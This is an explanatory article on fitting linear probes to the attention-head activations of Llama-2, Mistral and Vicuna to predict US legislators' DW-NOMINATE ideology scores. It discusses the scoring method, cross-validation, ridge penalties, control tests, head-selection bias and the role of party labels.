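# Linear probes that recover politicians' and news outlets' ideological positions from language model activations

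## Ideology scores, model activations and linear probes

Political scientists place members of the US Congress on a line from liberal to conservative by analysing their votes. Researchers can largely recover these positions from a large language model. They give the model each legislator's name, record some of the numbers it computes while processing the prompt (its activations), and fit a linear regression, called a linear probe, that predicts ideology scores from those numbers. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) introduced this method to politics, and later studies build on its set-up.

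For example, Voteview, UCLA's public database of congressional votes, lists 4,619 roll-call votes for Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts (*WARREN, Elizabeth (1949-)*). The standard method for summarising such a record gives Warren a score of −0.74 on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), according to Akashic's *Elizabeth Warren*, a profile that draws on Voteview's data. In The Hill's *Kamala Harris is extremely liberal*, the political scientist Mark Jones ranks Warren's record furthest left among the 45 Democratic senators who voted often enough in 2019–2020 for a reliable estimate.

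Kim and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a statement by Warren. Their prompt described her only as a politician in the United States and did not mention her party or votes. They recorded the model's internal numbers before it generated any text, multiplied about 4,000 of them by fitted weights, and added up the products. The sum fell on the liberal side, close to her position based on her voting record. Across 552 lawmakers, the predicted order and the order based on voting records had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order.

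### How DW-NOMINATE turns votes into positions

The score is DW-NOMINATE, short for Dynamic Weighted Nominal Three-Step Estimation, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Voteview's *About the project* compares the scores to a road map, where the distance between two legislators shows how similar their voting records are.

The map rests on a simple theory of voting. Each legislator has an ideal point, the outcome they like best, and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman give the example of a moderate hawk who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. For this legislator, $250 billion is worse, $200 billion is worse still, and $400 billion is too much. Each roll call has two points in the same space, one for the outcome if the bill passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Legislators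 usually vote for the nearer point, but votes also have causes that the map leaves out. In the authors' example, the hawk might back a smaller budget because a dovish niece has promised dinner and the opera.

Poole, Lewis and colleagues, in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, write the theory out for W-NOMINATE, a sibling of DW-NOMINATE with the same spatial logic. On a single dimension, an outcome at distance *d* from the legislator's ideal point has the utility

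u = β · exp(−w²d² / 2)

plus a random shock. The parameter β sets how much distance counts relative to the shocks, and *w* is a weight for the dimension. The probability of a yea is then

P(yea) = exp(u_yea) / (exp(u_yea) + exp(u_nay)).

The program starts from β = 15 and *w* = 0.5 before estimating better values. With those starting values, if the yea outcome is at −0.3 and the nay outcome is at +0.5, a legislator at −0.7 votes yea with probability 0.90. A legislator at +0.1, midway between the two outcomes, votes yea with probability 0.5.

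The random shocks account for mispredicted votes and also make it possible to estimate how far apart legislators are. If everyone always voted for the nearer option, the votes would reveal the legislators' order but little about the gaps between them. The method estimates those gaps from the pattern of occasional votes for the farther option, which are more common among legislators near a bill's midpoint than among those far from it.

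Nobody knows the ideal points or the bill locations in advance, so the program estimates both from the votes. If legislator A votes yea on two bills, B votes yea on the first and nay on the second, and C votes nay on both, then B plausibly belongs between A and C. The House has 435 members casting several hundred votes each, and the program searches for the positions that make those votes as probable as possible. W-NOMINATE fixes the legislators' positions and estimates the bills' locations, then fixes the bills' locations and re-estimates the legislators' positions, then adjusts β and the weights. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. It skips near-unanimous votes, where the losing side has less than 2.5 percent.

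The votes alone don't show which end of the line is liberal, so the analyst sets the direction by choosing a legislator whose score must be positive. Everson and colleagues stress that the scores are estimates within a model of voting, not "true values" of anything real.

### Two dimensions, and movement over time

NOMINATE usually places legislators on two dimensions. *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) interprets the first as conflict over government intervention in the economy for most of American history, and as the divide between liberals and conservatives in the modern era. The second captured the conflict between North and South, over slavery before the Civil War and over civil rights from the late 1930s to the mid-1970s. A Southern Democrat during the New Deal could be on the left of the first dimension and at the segregationist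 end of the second.

After 1980 the second dimension lost most of its importance. Carroll and colleagues describe the Congresses just before their 2015 release as nearly one-dimensional, with the model classifying at least 90 percent of individual votes correctly. Some commentators still use the second dimension, including CNN (2019), which treated it as a scale from party outsiders to insiders. The probing studies predict only the first dimension, which loses little for recent Congresses because one number per legislator captures most of the pattern in the votes.

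Versions of the NOMINATE score differ in how much they let a legislator's position change over a career. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) describes DW-NOMINATE as letting ideal points drift in a straight line over time. The scores that most people download don't allow this drift. Voteview's *Data* (2021) explains that the main NOMINATE column assumes one fixed position per career, while a separate column, the Nokken-Poole estimate, treats each Congress on its own. A fixed score for a member of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) therefore also reflects any votes the member cast in earlier or later Congresses.

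House members and senators vote on different bills, so putting both on one scale requires a link between the chambers. *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) uses the 650 people who had served in both as that link.

All of these versions rest on assumptions that suit some periods better than others. Schickler and Caughey (2016), in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, argue that DW-NOMINATE handles rapid or reversing ideological change poorly, and they find that a more flexible model fits the Southern Democrats of the New Deal better. They also argue that the first dimension is hard to interpret in the 1920s because party lines did not match the main ideological disputes. A probe that predicts the score well in such a period might not be predicting ideology.

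### Why some left-wing members look moderate

The score summarises how a politician votes, which can differ from what the politician plainly believes, even in a recent Congress. In June 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who supported the Green New Deal and the abolition of the immigration agency ICE, ranked only 29th most liberal among 56 new House Democrats. Jeff Lewis, who leads Voteview, traced the ranking to a handful of protest votes. On one spending bill she was the only Democrat to vote nay, while only ten Republicans voted yea. The method gave her nay vote a probability of 1.8 percent, even at the moderate position it had assigned her.

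On a line, each vote has a single cutting point, with yeas on one side and nays on the other. No cutting point fits when the left rejects a bill as too timid and the right rejects it as too generous. If a large group of left-wing members votes with the Republicans, the algorithm gives the vote less weight because it did not divide liberals from conservatives very sharply. If only one does, the easiest way to fit the vote is to move that member to the right. Moving a lone defector toward the other party works well for Susan Collins, the Maine Republican, whose lone departures from her party do indicate that she is a moderate.

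Ocasio-Cortez's many votes with other liberals do not move her score back to the left either. On most roll calls, the method predicts that moderate and left-wing Democrats will vote the same way, so those votes fit about equally well at either position.

A month later the same thing happened to three of her colleagues. In *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, Lewis points to a vote on emergency border funding in which those four were the only Democrats to side with nearly every Republican. Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib had been among the three most liberal newcomers on the scale, and votes like this one moved them towards the middle of their party. Lewis expected them to drift left again as Congress took more votes that separated progressives from everyone else. They had not done so in the January 2026 version of the ranking, where Omar ranked 33rd among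 the same class of new Democrats, with a score of −0.296, and Tlaib 34th, with −0.290.

These cases are questionable labels for fitting a probe. A language model learns from text, and press coverage presents Omar as a left-winger. A probe that put her at the left edge of the party would look less accurate when compared with her score of −0.296. To reproduce that score, a probe would have to pick up something closer to the roll calls, or to the published score itself.

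### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate longer text, it selects one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

Inside the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers that changes as the computation proceeds. In Llama-2-7b-chat the list has 4,096 entries. The model consists of a stack of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer computes new vectors from the current ones and adds them in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update at layer ℓ is

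r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then brings over a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in every layer, or 1,024 in total. Each head takes in its own compressed version of the residual stream and computes 128 numbers, which another matrix expands to 4,096 before they are added to the residual stream.

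An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in this process, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the 128 numbers from head 18 in layer 15. Kim and colleagues probe each head's output separately. This is reasonable, as Nourji notes, because each head adds its own contribution to the stream, and a researcher can examine that contribution apart from the rest.

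The choice of token also matters. Probing studies record activations at the last token, and the prompt about Warren ends with "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". The initial vector for "that" is the same whichever senator the prompt names, so any information specific to Warren must have come from earlier tokens through attention heads. This information is useful at the last token because the model must next predict what Warren said.

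### Linear probes and directions

A linear probe on one head takes the head's 128 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₈, and computes

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈,

where ŷ is the predicted score. To find the weights θ, the researcher runs the model on many names whose scores are already available and chooses the weights that keep the squared prediction errors small. The language model itself stays as it was. With 128 weights and only a few hundred legislators, ordinary regression can latch on to coincidences, so Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights.

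Geometrically, each legislator's activation is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the weights θ form an arrow in that space. The predicted score depends only on how far along the arrow the point lies, so moving the point at right angles to the arrow doesn't change the score. If the probe works, liberals lie towards one end of the arrow and conservatives towards the other, with Collins somewhere between Warren and the Republican right.

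Many researchers suspect that language models generally represent important concepts as directions in activation space. Kim and colleagues call this idea "often underspecified" and adopt a testable version, in which a linear probe should predict the concept accurately and a more flexible probe should do no better. A flexible probe might work out the answer itself from scattered information in the activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum and is much less able to do this, so its success is better evidence that the model has already organised the information along a line.

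A successful probe is still limited evidence. As Nourji points out, it shows that the information is linearly accessible, but not whether the model uses that direction when it produces text. The probe may also detect something only correlated with ideology.

The closest precedent is work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024), who showed that linear probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations on its name, and that non-linear probes did no better. They also found linear representations of time, using probes that predicted dates. Kim and colleagues adopt their ridge regression and their comparison with non-linear probes.

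The analogy is imperfect because Omar's DW-NOMINATE score, unlike Boston's latitude, depends on a statistical model. An error in predicting a latitude comes from the probe or the language model, but a mismatch with an ideology score may also come from a flaw in the score.

### Measuring accuracy with five legislators

The example below uses five legislators to show how researchers grade a probe. Warren's actual score comes from Akashic, Collins's from Akashic's *Susan Collins*, and the other three from Lewis's table, with rounding. The predictions are invented.

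| Legislator | Actual score | Actual rank | Predicted score | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | −0.74 | 1 | −0.60 | 1 |
| Lauren Underwood | −0.59 | 2 | −0.40 | 3 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −0.33 | 3 | −0.50 | 2 |
| Max Rose | −0.18 | 4 | −0.10 | 4 |
| Susan Collins | +0.12 | 5 | +0.20 | 5 |

Spearman correlation uses only the two columns of ranks, not the scores. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a legislator's two ranks and *n* is the number of legislators. The invented probe swaps Underwood and Ocasio-Cortez and ranks everyone else correctly. Those two legislators are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 2. With n = 5, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

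R-squared divides the sum of the squared prediction errors by the sum of the squared distances of the actual scores from their average, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that gave every legislator the average score would get 0. Here the squared errors sum to 0.097 and the squared distances to 0.460, so R-squared is about 0.79.

Spearman's ρ and R-squared can differ widely. Halving all of the probe's predictions would put Warren at −0.30 and Collins at +0.10. The order would be unchanged and ρ would still be 0.9, but R-squared would fall to 0.20. Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap when they fitted probes to the cubes of the DW-NOMINATE scores. Cubing keeps the order but squeezes the moderates together, which makes the target harder for a weighted sum to match. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best Spearman correlation fell only from 0.854 to 0.842, while R-squared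 fell from 0.82 to 0.61. Most of the probing results are Spearman correlations, so they measure how well a probe orders politicians and are much weaker evidence of whether it gets the distances between them right.

Either number means little if it is computed on the same legislators the probe was fitted to. With 128 weights and five legislators, an unpenalised regression can almost always match all five scores exactly, even if the scores are shuffled at random. Cross-validation avoids this problem by testing the probe on legislators left out of the fitting. In the small example, the researcher would fit the probe on four legislators, predict the fifth, and repeat until each had been left out once. Kim and colleagues split their 552 lawmakers at random into two halves, fit on one half and predict the other, then swap the halves and average the two Spearman correlations. The language model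 was probably still trained on text about the held-out lawmakers, likely including their published scores.

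## How a probe for legislators' scores is built and tested

Kim and colleagues used the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) because it ended before September 2022, the cutoff for Llama-2's pretraining text. Their experiment included 552 politicians, with 449 from the House (435 original voting members, six non-voting delegates and eight from seat changes), 102 from the Senate, and the president.

They ran the same procedure on three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct, and Vicuna-7b. All three have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so finding the same result in those two models is weaker confirmation than finding it in Llama-2 and Mistral.

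The researchers used the same prompt template for every lawmaker, changing only the name. The user's turn is "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States." The template also begins the assistant's reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that", which the model would have to continue.

It is unclear how much the prompt's wording matters for politicians, but there is evidence for places and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the precedent for these probes, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) put different text before each name. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made little or no difference to the probe's accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy a good deal, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat. If the same holds for politicians, most sensible templates should work about equally well.

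### One head or the whole residual stream

The probes use the 128-number vector from each attention head, taken before the model expands it back to 4,096 numbers. One prompt gives 1,024 of these vectors, so all 552 prompts give about 72 million numbers.

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced this head-by-head approach in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to find heads that distinguish true answers from false ones. They fitted a separate probe to every head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. Many heads in each layer did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3 percent of the validation pairs correctly. This variation is a good reason to look at heads separately. They also wanted to change the model's answers by shifting its activations, and working on a few heads let them do this without intervening in the rest of the model.

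An alternative is to probe the whole residual stream, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, instead of individual attention heads. A probe on the stream can combine information that no single head carries. It also leaves only about 32 layers to search instead of 1,024 heads, which matters for the selection problem below.

Gurnee and Tegmark had between 19,838 and 39,585 names per dataset, enough to fit 4,096 weights or more. The Congress dataset has only 552, and half of them must be left out of the fitting. An unpenalised regression with 4,096 weights could match any set of scores for the remaining 276 lawmakers exactly. The 128 numbers from a single attention head suit a dataset of this size much better.

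Gurnee and Tegmark also tried an intermediate approach. They projected the residual stream onto its principal components, the few directions along which the names' activations varied most, and fitted the probe to those. This cuts the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The rank correlation rose quickly as they added components, while R-squared needed many more. If the main goal is to recover the order of politicians, a few dozen components of the stream seem a reasonable alternative to single heads.

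### The last token or an average

Kim and colleagues do not say at which token they record activations, but two later studies that follow their set-up use the last token of the prompt. One is Nourji's, and the other is *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis supervised by Aaron Schein, one of Kim's co-authors.

Other studies use different tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the name. For newspaper headlines, however, they got better results from a full stop added after the headline, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its end. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) averages over several of the last tokens and adjusts how many it includes.

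Averaging over token positions makes sense if information about the politician is spread across several of them, but it can also dilute the signal. In a model of this kind, information flows only forwards, so tokens before the name contain no information about who the politician is. The first fragment of a surname may not be enough to identify the politician either. Averaging over the few words after the second mention of the name would avoid both problems, but it would add one more setting to choose.

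### A regression or a classifier

Li and colleagues had yes-or-no labels, so they used a logistic classifier, which turns the weighted sum of activations into a probability. Someone studying Congress could do the same by labelling each lawmaker liberal or conservative. Such labels are easy to get and robust to odd scores like Ilhan Omar's, because she is labelled liberal however much her protest votes shift her exact position. But Susan Collins and Rand Paul get the same label, so the classifier isn't trained to place Collins closer to the Democrats. DW-NOMINATE scores record that difference, and a regression uses it.

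An even simpler method is to subtract the average activations for liberals from the average for conservatives, which gives a direction from liberal to conservative. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses difference-of-means directions for pain and emotion, and ridge regression for places and dates. A difference of means needs no penalty and is hard to overfit, but it ignores the differences within each group.

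### Fitting 128 weights to 276 lawmakers

For each head, the ridge probe minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ(θ₁² + … + θ₁₂₈²),

where yᵢ is lawmaker *i*'s DW-NOMINATE score, xᵢ is the head's activation for that lawmaker's prompt, and λ sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. Now put the activations into a matrix X with one row per lawmaker and the scores into a column y. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)θ = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

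θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Gurnee and Tegmark use this solution, and so does *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes for the base forms and inflections of words. The solution requires a single calculation instead of iterative training, so fitting a thousand probes takes little compute.

The penalty matters because each fit has only about two lawmakers per weight. If a head's activations were pure noise, ordinary regression (λ = 0) would still account for about 128/276, or 46 percent, of the variation in the training lawmakers' scores, but none of the variation in the scores of lawmakers left out of training.

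Overfitting also worsens predictions when the head carries a signal. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the squared error of an ordinary regression on new lawmakers is about 1 + 128/(276 − 128 − 1), or 1.87, times what it would be with perfectly estimated weights. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), the earlier conference paper behind the thesis, adds a second reason for the penalty. The 128 numbers carry overlapping information, so ordinary regression can give two similar numbers huge weights of opposite sign.

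The ridge penalty multiplies the ordinary estimate of the weight along each principal direction of the 128-dimensional space by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the lawmakers' squared coordinates along that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99 percent of its weight, and one with s² = 0.1 keeps 9 percent. Lawmakers hardly differ along the second direction, so the ordinary estimate of its weight would be very unreliable.

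Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ. The table gives the cross-validated Spearman correlation of the best head at each value.

| λ | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| 0.001 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 0.848 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
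| 1000 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.845 |

The probes use λ = 1 for all three models, although 0.1 is very slightly better for Vicuna. Values from 0.1 to 1,000 all give results within about 0.02 of the best, so the exact choice hardly matters. The ridge penalty improves the probe but isn't needed to find the signal, since the best head stays above 0.81 without it.

Kim and colleagues chose λ using the same kind of cross-validated score that they report. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned it inside the training set, as did *World Properties without World Models*, which tried at least twenty values. With a curve this flat, the difference should be tiny. Kim and colleagues' published formula also has no intercept, a constant added to every prediction, while *World Properties without World Models* includes one. The intercept does not directly change how a single probe ranks lawmakers, but without it the 128 weights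 have to set the overall level of the predictions as well as separate the lawmakers.

### Accuracy on held-out lawmakers

In the two-fold test, the best head in each model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Many other heads came close, especially in the middle layers, where correlations around 0.8 were common. The tenth-best head in Llama-2-7b-chat reached 0.837.

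Nourji repeated the experiment on the same 552 people and again got 0.854 for Llama-2. Two newer models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 0.881 and 0.833. Nourji also compared the best head's correlation on the training half of the lawmakers with its correlation on the rest, and found a gap of 0.023 for Llama-2, 0.010 for Llama-3.1 and 0.019 for Qwen. By this measure, the penalty keeps overfitting small.

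Two folds are a cautious choice. Five folds would leave about 442 lawmakers for each fit, which would probably make the probes a little more accurate. Each test group would shrink to about 110 lawmakers, so its correlation would be noisier, though averaging over the five groups would offset much of that. Repeating the two-fold split with many random partitions would improve the test with little extra computation, by showing how much the result depends on which lawmakers are in which half.

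However many folds are used, random splits can't show whether the model represents a quantity or the probe computes it from other features. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still appear to read latitude by giving each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. To check for this, they held out whole countries from the training data. For places around the world in Llama-2-70b, an error measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe still did much better than chance, but it placed the held-out countries in roughly the right direction from one another, not at the right coordinates.

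A probe for Congress could likewise add up features for party, state and caucus. Splitting the members into random halves cannot rule this out, because both halves contain members of all the large groups. Leaving out all the members from a state, or everyone in the Freedom Caucus, would be a harder test.

### Averaging over heads

A prediction can also draw on several heads at once. Kim and colleagues ranked the heads by cross-validated correlation, took the best K, and averaged their probes' predictions:

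ŷ_K = (1/K) Σ θ̂_h·x_h, summing over the K best heads.

They then evaluated the averages in another round of cross-validation, so the figures for K = 1 differ slightly from those for the best single heads.

| Heads averaged (K) | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| 64 | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.881 |
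| 96 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.879 |
| 128 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.877 |
| 256 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first eight heads. The researchers use K = 32 as their standard, which gives 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Beyond 32 heads, the average slowly gets worse as less accurate heads are added, but half of all the heads in Llama-2 together still give 0.848.

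The gain from averaging is surprisingly small, and this is informative. Treat each probe's prediction as the true score plus an error, let all errors have variance σ², and let *c* be the correlation between the errors of any two probes. The error variance of the average is then

σ² (c + (1 − c)/K).

If the 32 probes made unrelated errors, *c* would be 0 and averaging them would cut the error variance to 1/32 of a single probe's, raising the correlation from 0.854 to about 0.99. It rose only to 0.870, which gives a *c* of about 0.86 if every head is as accurate as the best one. The true figure is somewhat lower because the other heads are weaker, but the heads clearly misplace mostly the same people in the same direction. This could be because they all carry the same information about a lawmaker, or because the lawmaker's score is itself odd, as with the protest voters.

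Instead of averaging the heads, one could join their 32 activations into a single vector and fit one regression to it. But that regression would have the same problem as one fitted to the residual stream, with 4,096 weights to estimate from only 276 lawmakers. Averaging adds no weights, and it makes the result depend less on any one head, which is useful because the top heads are nearly tied.

### Linear and non-linear probes

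To check whether more flexible probes do better, Kim and colleagues also fitted a small neural network to each head,

ŷ = A·ReLU(Bx + b) + a,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and A, B, *a* and *b* are all fitted. Such a probe could capture a curved relationship, for example if moderates lay off to one side instead of between the two parties.

Non-linear probes had no consistent advantage over linear ones. The best non-linear probe reached 0.855 in Llama-2, against 0.854 for the best linear probe. The non-linear probe did better in Vicuna, with 0.872 against 0.861, and worse in Mistral, with 0.838 against 0.846.

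Researchers disagree about whether to use linear or non-linear probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reports that some prefer linear probes because they are less prone to memorising the training data, while others object that some features may not be linearly separable. That paper uses a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* argues that non-linear probes, which are more accurate, also lead to a better choice of attention heads. This is a sensible reason to use them for finding useful heads, but it is less helpful for understanding how the model organises the information.

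The results for Congress are compatible with a linear representation, but they are weaker evidence against a mildly curved one than the geographical results are, because there are far fewer lawmakers to fit a non-linear probe to. Gurnee and Tegmark's non-linear probes had 256 hidden neurons. A probe of that size on a 128-number head would have 33,281 adjustable numbers and only 276 lawmakers to fit them to, so it might miss a real curve for lack of data. Gurnee and Tegmark had tens of thousands of names and still found that non-linear probes improved little on linear ones. For world places in Llama-2-70b, R-squared rose only from 0.911 to 0.926.

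### Cubed, oscillating and shuffled scores

The 1,024 heads might also hold so much information that some probe could predict any label. To test this, Kim and colleagues kept the activations but cubed the scores, replaced each score *y* with sin(10y), or shuffled the scores at random among the lawmakers.

| Model | Measure | Original | Cubed | sin(10y) | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Spearman | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.551 | 0.152 |
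| Mistral-7b-instruct | Spearman | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.534 | 0.140 |
| Vicuna-7b | Spearman | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.558 | 0.156 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | R-squared | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.298 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | R-squared | 0.832 | 0.601 | 0.260 | 0.025 |
| Vicuna-7b | R-squared | 0.830 | 0.626 | 0.303 | 0.012 |

The sine is a stronger test than the cube because it scrambles the lawmakers' order. In a news article about voting in Congress, Lange gives scores of −0.65 for Pramila Jayapal, who led the Congressional Progressive Caucus, −0.05 for the maverick Democrat Joe Manchin, and 0.85 for Ralph Norman of the House Freedom Caucus. Multiplying by ten and taking the sine (in radians) turns these into −0.22, −0.48 and 0.80, which puts Jayapal to the right of Manchin. It also moves Jayapal far from Warren, her neighbour on the left of the party, whose score changes from −0.74 to −0.90. A weighted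 sum that tracks ideology cannot reproduce these changes.

The probes did much worse on the sine, as expected if the activations are arranged by ideology and not by some arbitrary function of it. But 0.55 is still well above the shuffled result. Party probably accounts for much of this. A Democrat at −0.4 gets a sine of 0.76 and a Republican at +0.5 gets −0.96, so a probe that separates the parties can predict part of the sine without any finer information. The sine test shows that the heads can't predict everything equally well, but it doesn't measure how finely they rank members of the same party.

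The test with shuffled scores resembles the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which compares linear and non-linear probes and looks for ones that are accurate on a real linguistic task but poor at a task with arbitrary labels. In those control tasks, the same word can appear in both training and test sentences, so a flexible probe can memorise its arbitrary label. In the Congress data, each lawmaker appears only once. After shuffling, a held-out lawmaker's score is unrelated to the activations, so no probe can predict it, however flexible, and the expected correlation for any one head is zero. Nourji, who also shuffled the scores, reports that performance fell to about zero. The correlation of 0.15 in the shuffled test therefore needs another explanation.

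### Choosing the best of 1,024 heads

Kim and colleagues describe 0.15 as "chance performance". That figure comes from picking the best of 1,024 heads after seeing the results, so it is not the chance level for a head chosen in advance.

When two rankings of *n* people are unrelated, their Spearman correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With half of Congress, n = 276, so the standard deviation is 0.060. Averaging the correlations from two independent halves divides this by √2, giving 0.043. A single attention head whose predictions are unrelated to the legislators' scores will therefore usually get an average correlation between −0.09 and +0.09.

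But there are 1,024 heads. About ten useless heads out of 1,024 would score above 0.10 by luck. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. That gives

3.25 × 0.043 ≈ 0.14.

The three shuffled results were 0.140, 0.152 and 0.156, so selection is enough to explain them. The calculation is approximate for two reasons. Heads in the same model resemble one another, which lowers the expected maximum. Each half also supplies the training data for the other, so the two halves' results are not really independent, and this raises the expected maximum.

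Selecting the best head slightly inflates the correlation of 0.85 but can't explain it. If there were no true correlation, 0.85 would be about 20 standard deviations above zero. For a true correlation near 0.85 and 552 lawmakers, the sampling error is a little over 0.01. If 32 heads were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would look about two sampling errors better than it was, or between 0.02 and 0.03. The heads' errors overlap heavily, so the real inflation is probably nearer 0.01.

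An error of 0.01 doesn't affect the claim that the heads carry ideological information, but it matters for finer comparisons. The best heads of the three models score within 0.015 of one another, which is too close to conclude that Vicuna represents ideology better than Mistral. Head 18 in layer 15 of Llama-2 leads the runner-up by only 0.009, which is too little to conclude that it is special.

The remedy is to choose the head on some lawmakers and score it on others. With 552 people, a researcher could proceed as follows:

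1. Split the lawmakers into halves A and B.
2. Using only A, compare all the heads and penalties by cross-validation and choose the best combination.
3. Refit that head's probe on all of A.
4. Predict the scores in B and compute one correlation.
5. Swap A and B, repeat, and average the two results.

Ordinary two-fold testing keeps B out of the fitting of the weights but not out of the choice of head, because it picks the head that did best on both halves. Under the stricter procedure, shuffled scores should give a correlation close to zero instead of 0.15, because a head that fits A by chance is no more likely to fit B. When averaging 32 heads, those heads should also be chosen using A alone, because another round of cross-validation does not undo a choice that already used everyone's scores.

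Step 2 may look wasteful, since splitting A again would leave only 138 lawmakers to fit 128 weights. Ridge regression offers a way round this. If ŷᵢ is the fitted value for lawmaker *i*, and hᵢ is the *i*-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, then the error the probe would make if it had been fitted without that lawmaker is exactly

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

One fit thus gives the leave-one-out errors for all of A's 276 lawmakers. Gurnee and Tegmark use this kind of shortcut to choose λ within their training data, and it would work equally well for choosing heads.

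How much it matters to choose and score heads on separate data depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues rank heads by their accuracy on a validation set, then judge the chosen heads by the answers the model gives when they shift its activations. Zhang's thesis also ranks heads on a validation set, by R-squared instead of Spearman correlation, before using them to steer the model. A slightly inflated probe score does little harm here because the final test is the model's output. Kim and colleagues' test on news outlets also avoids the problem because they chose the heads using only lawmakers.

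For small groups, though, picking the best head can produce a high correlation even if no head carries information about ideology. In a parliament with 50 members, the correlations for such heads would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 1,024 would reach about 0.46.

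## How much of the accuracy a party label would give

Picking the best of 1,024 attention heads adds perhaps 0.01 to a correlation of 0.85 by luck. Party membership could account for far more of the correlation. About half of all possible pairs of lawmakers have one Democrat and one Republican, and in the 116th Congress the Republican in each of these pairs had the more conservative score. A probe that detected only party would therefore order all of these pairs correctly.

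### Two clusters with a gap between them

The parties in Congress used to overlap ideologically. Pew Research Center, in *The polarization in today’s Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022), counted 144 House Republicans in 1971–72 who were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, and 52 House Democrats who were less liberal than the most liberal Republican. The House has had no overlap since 2002 and the Senate none since 2004.

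The gap between the parties is also wide. According to Pew Research Center, the average House Democrat scored −0.38 and the average House Republican 0.51 in 2021–22. Lange puts the distance between the middles of the two parties at 0.89 for the House elected in 2018 (the 116th Congress). Quartz's *Are Democrats changing too quickly* gives similar House medians for 2018, −0.40 for Democrats and 0.50 for Republicans.

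The gap comes from party-line voting. In 2019, most Democrats opposed most Republicans on 68 percent of House roll calls, according to Brookings' *Political Polarization in Congress and Changing Voting Alignments* (2024). On those votes, House Democrats sided with their party 98 percent of the time and House Republicans 92 percent. In 1972, the parties split this way on 27 percent of roll calls, and Democrats sided with their party 70 percent of the time and Republicans 76 percent.

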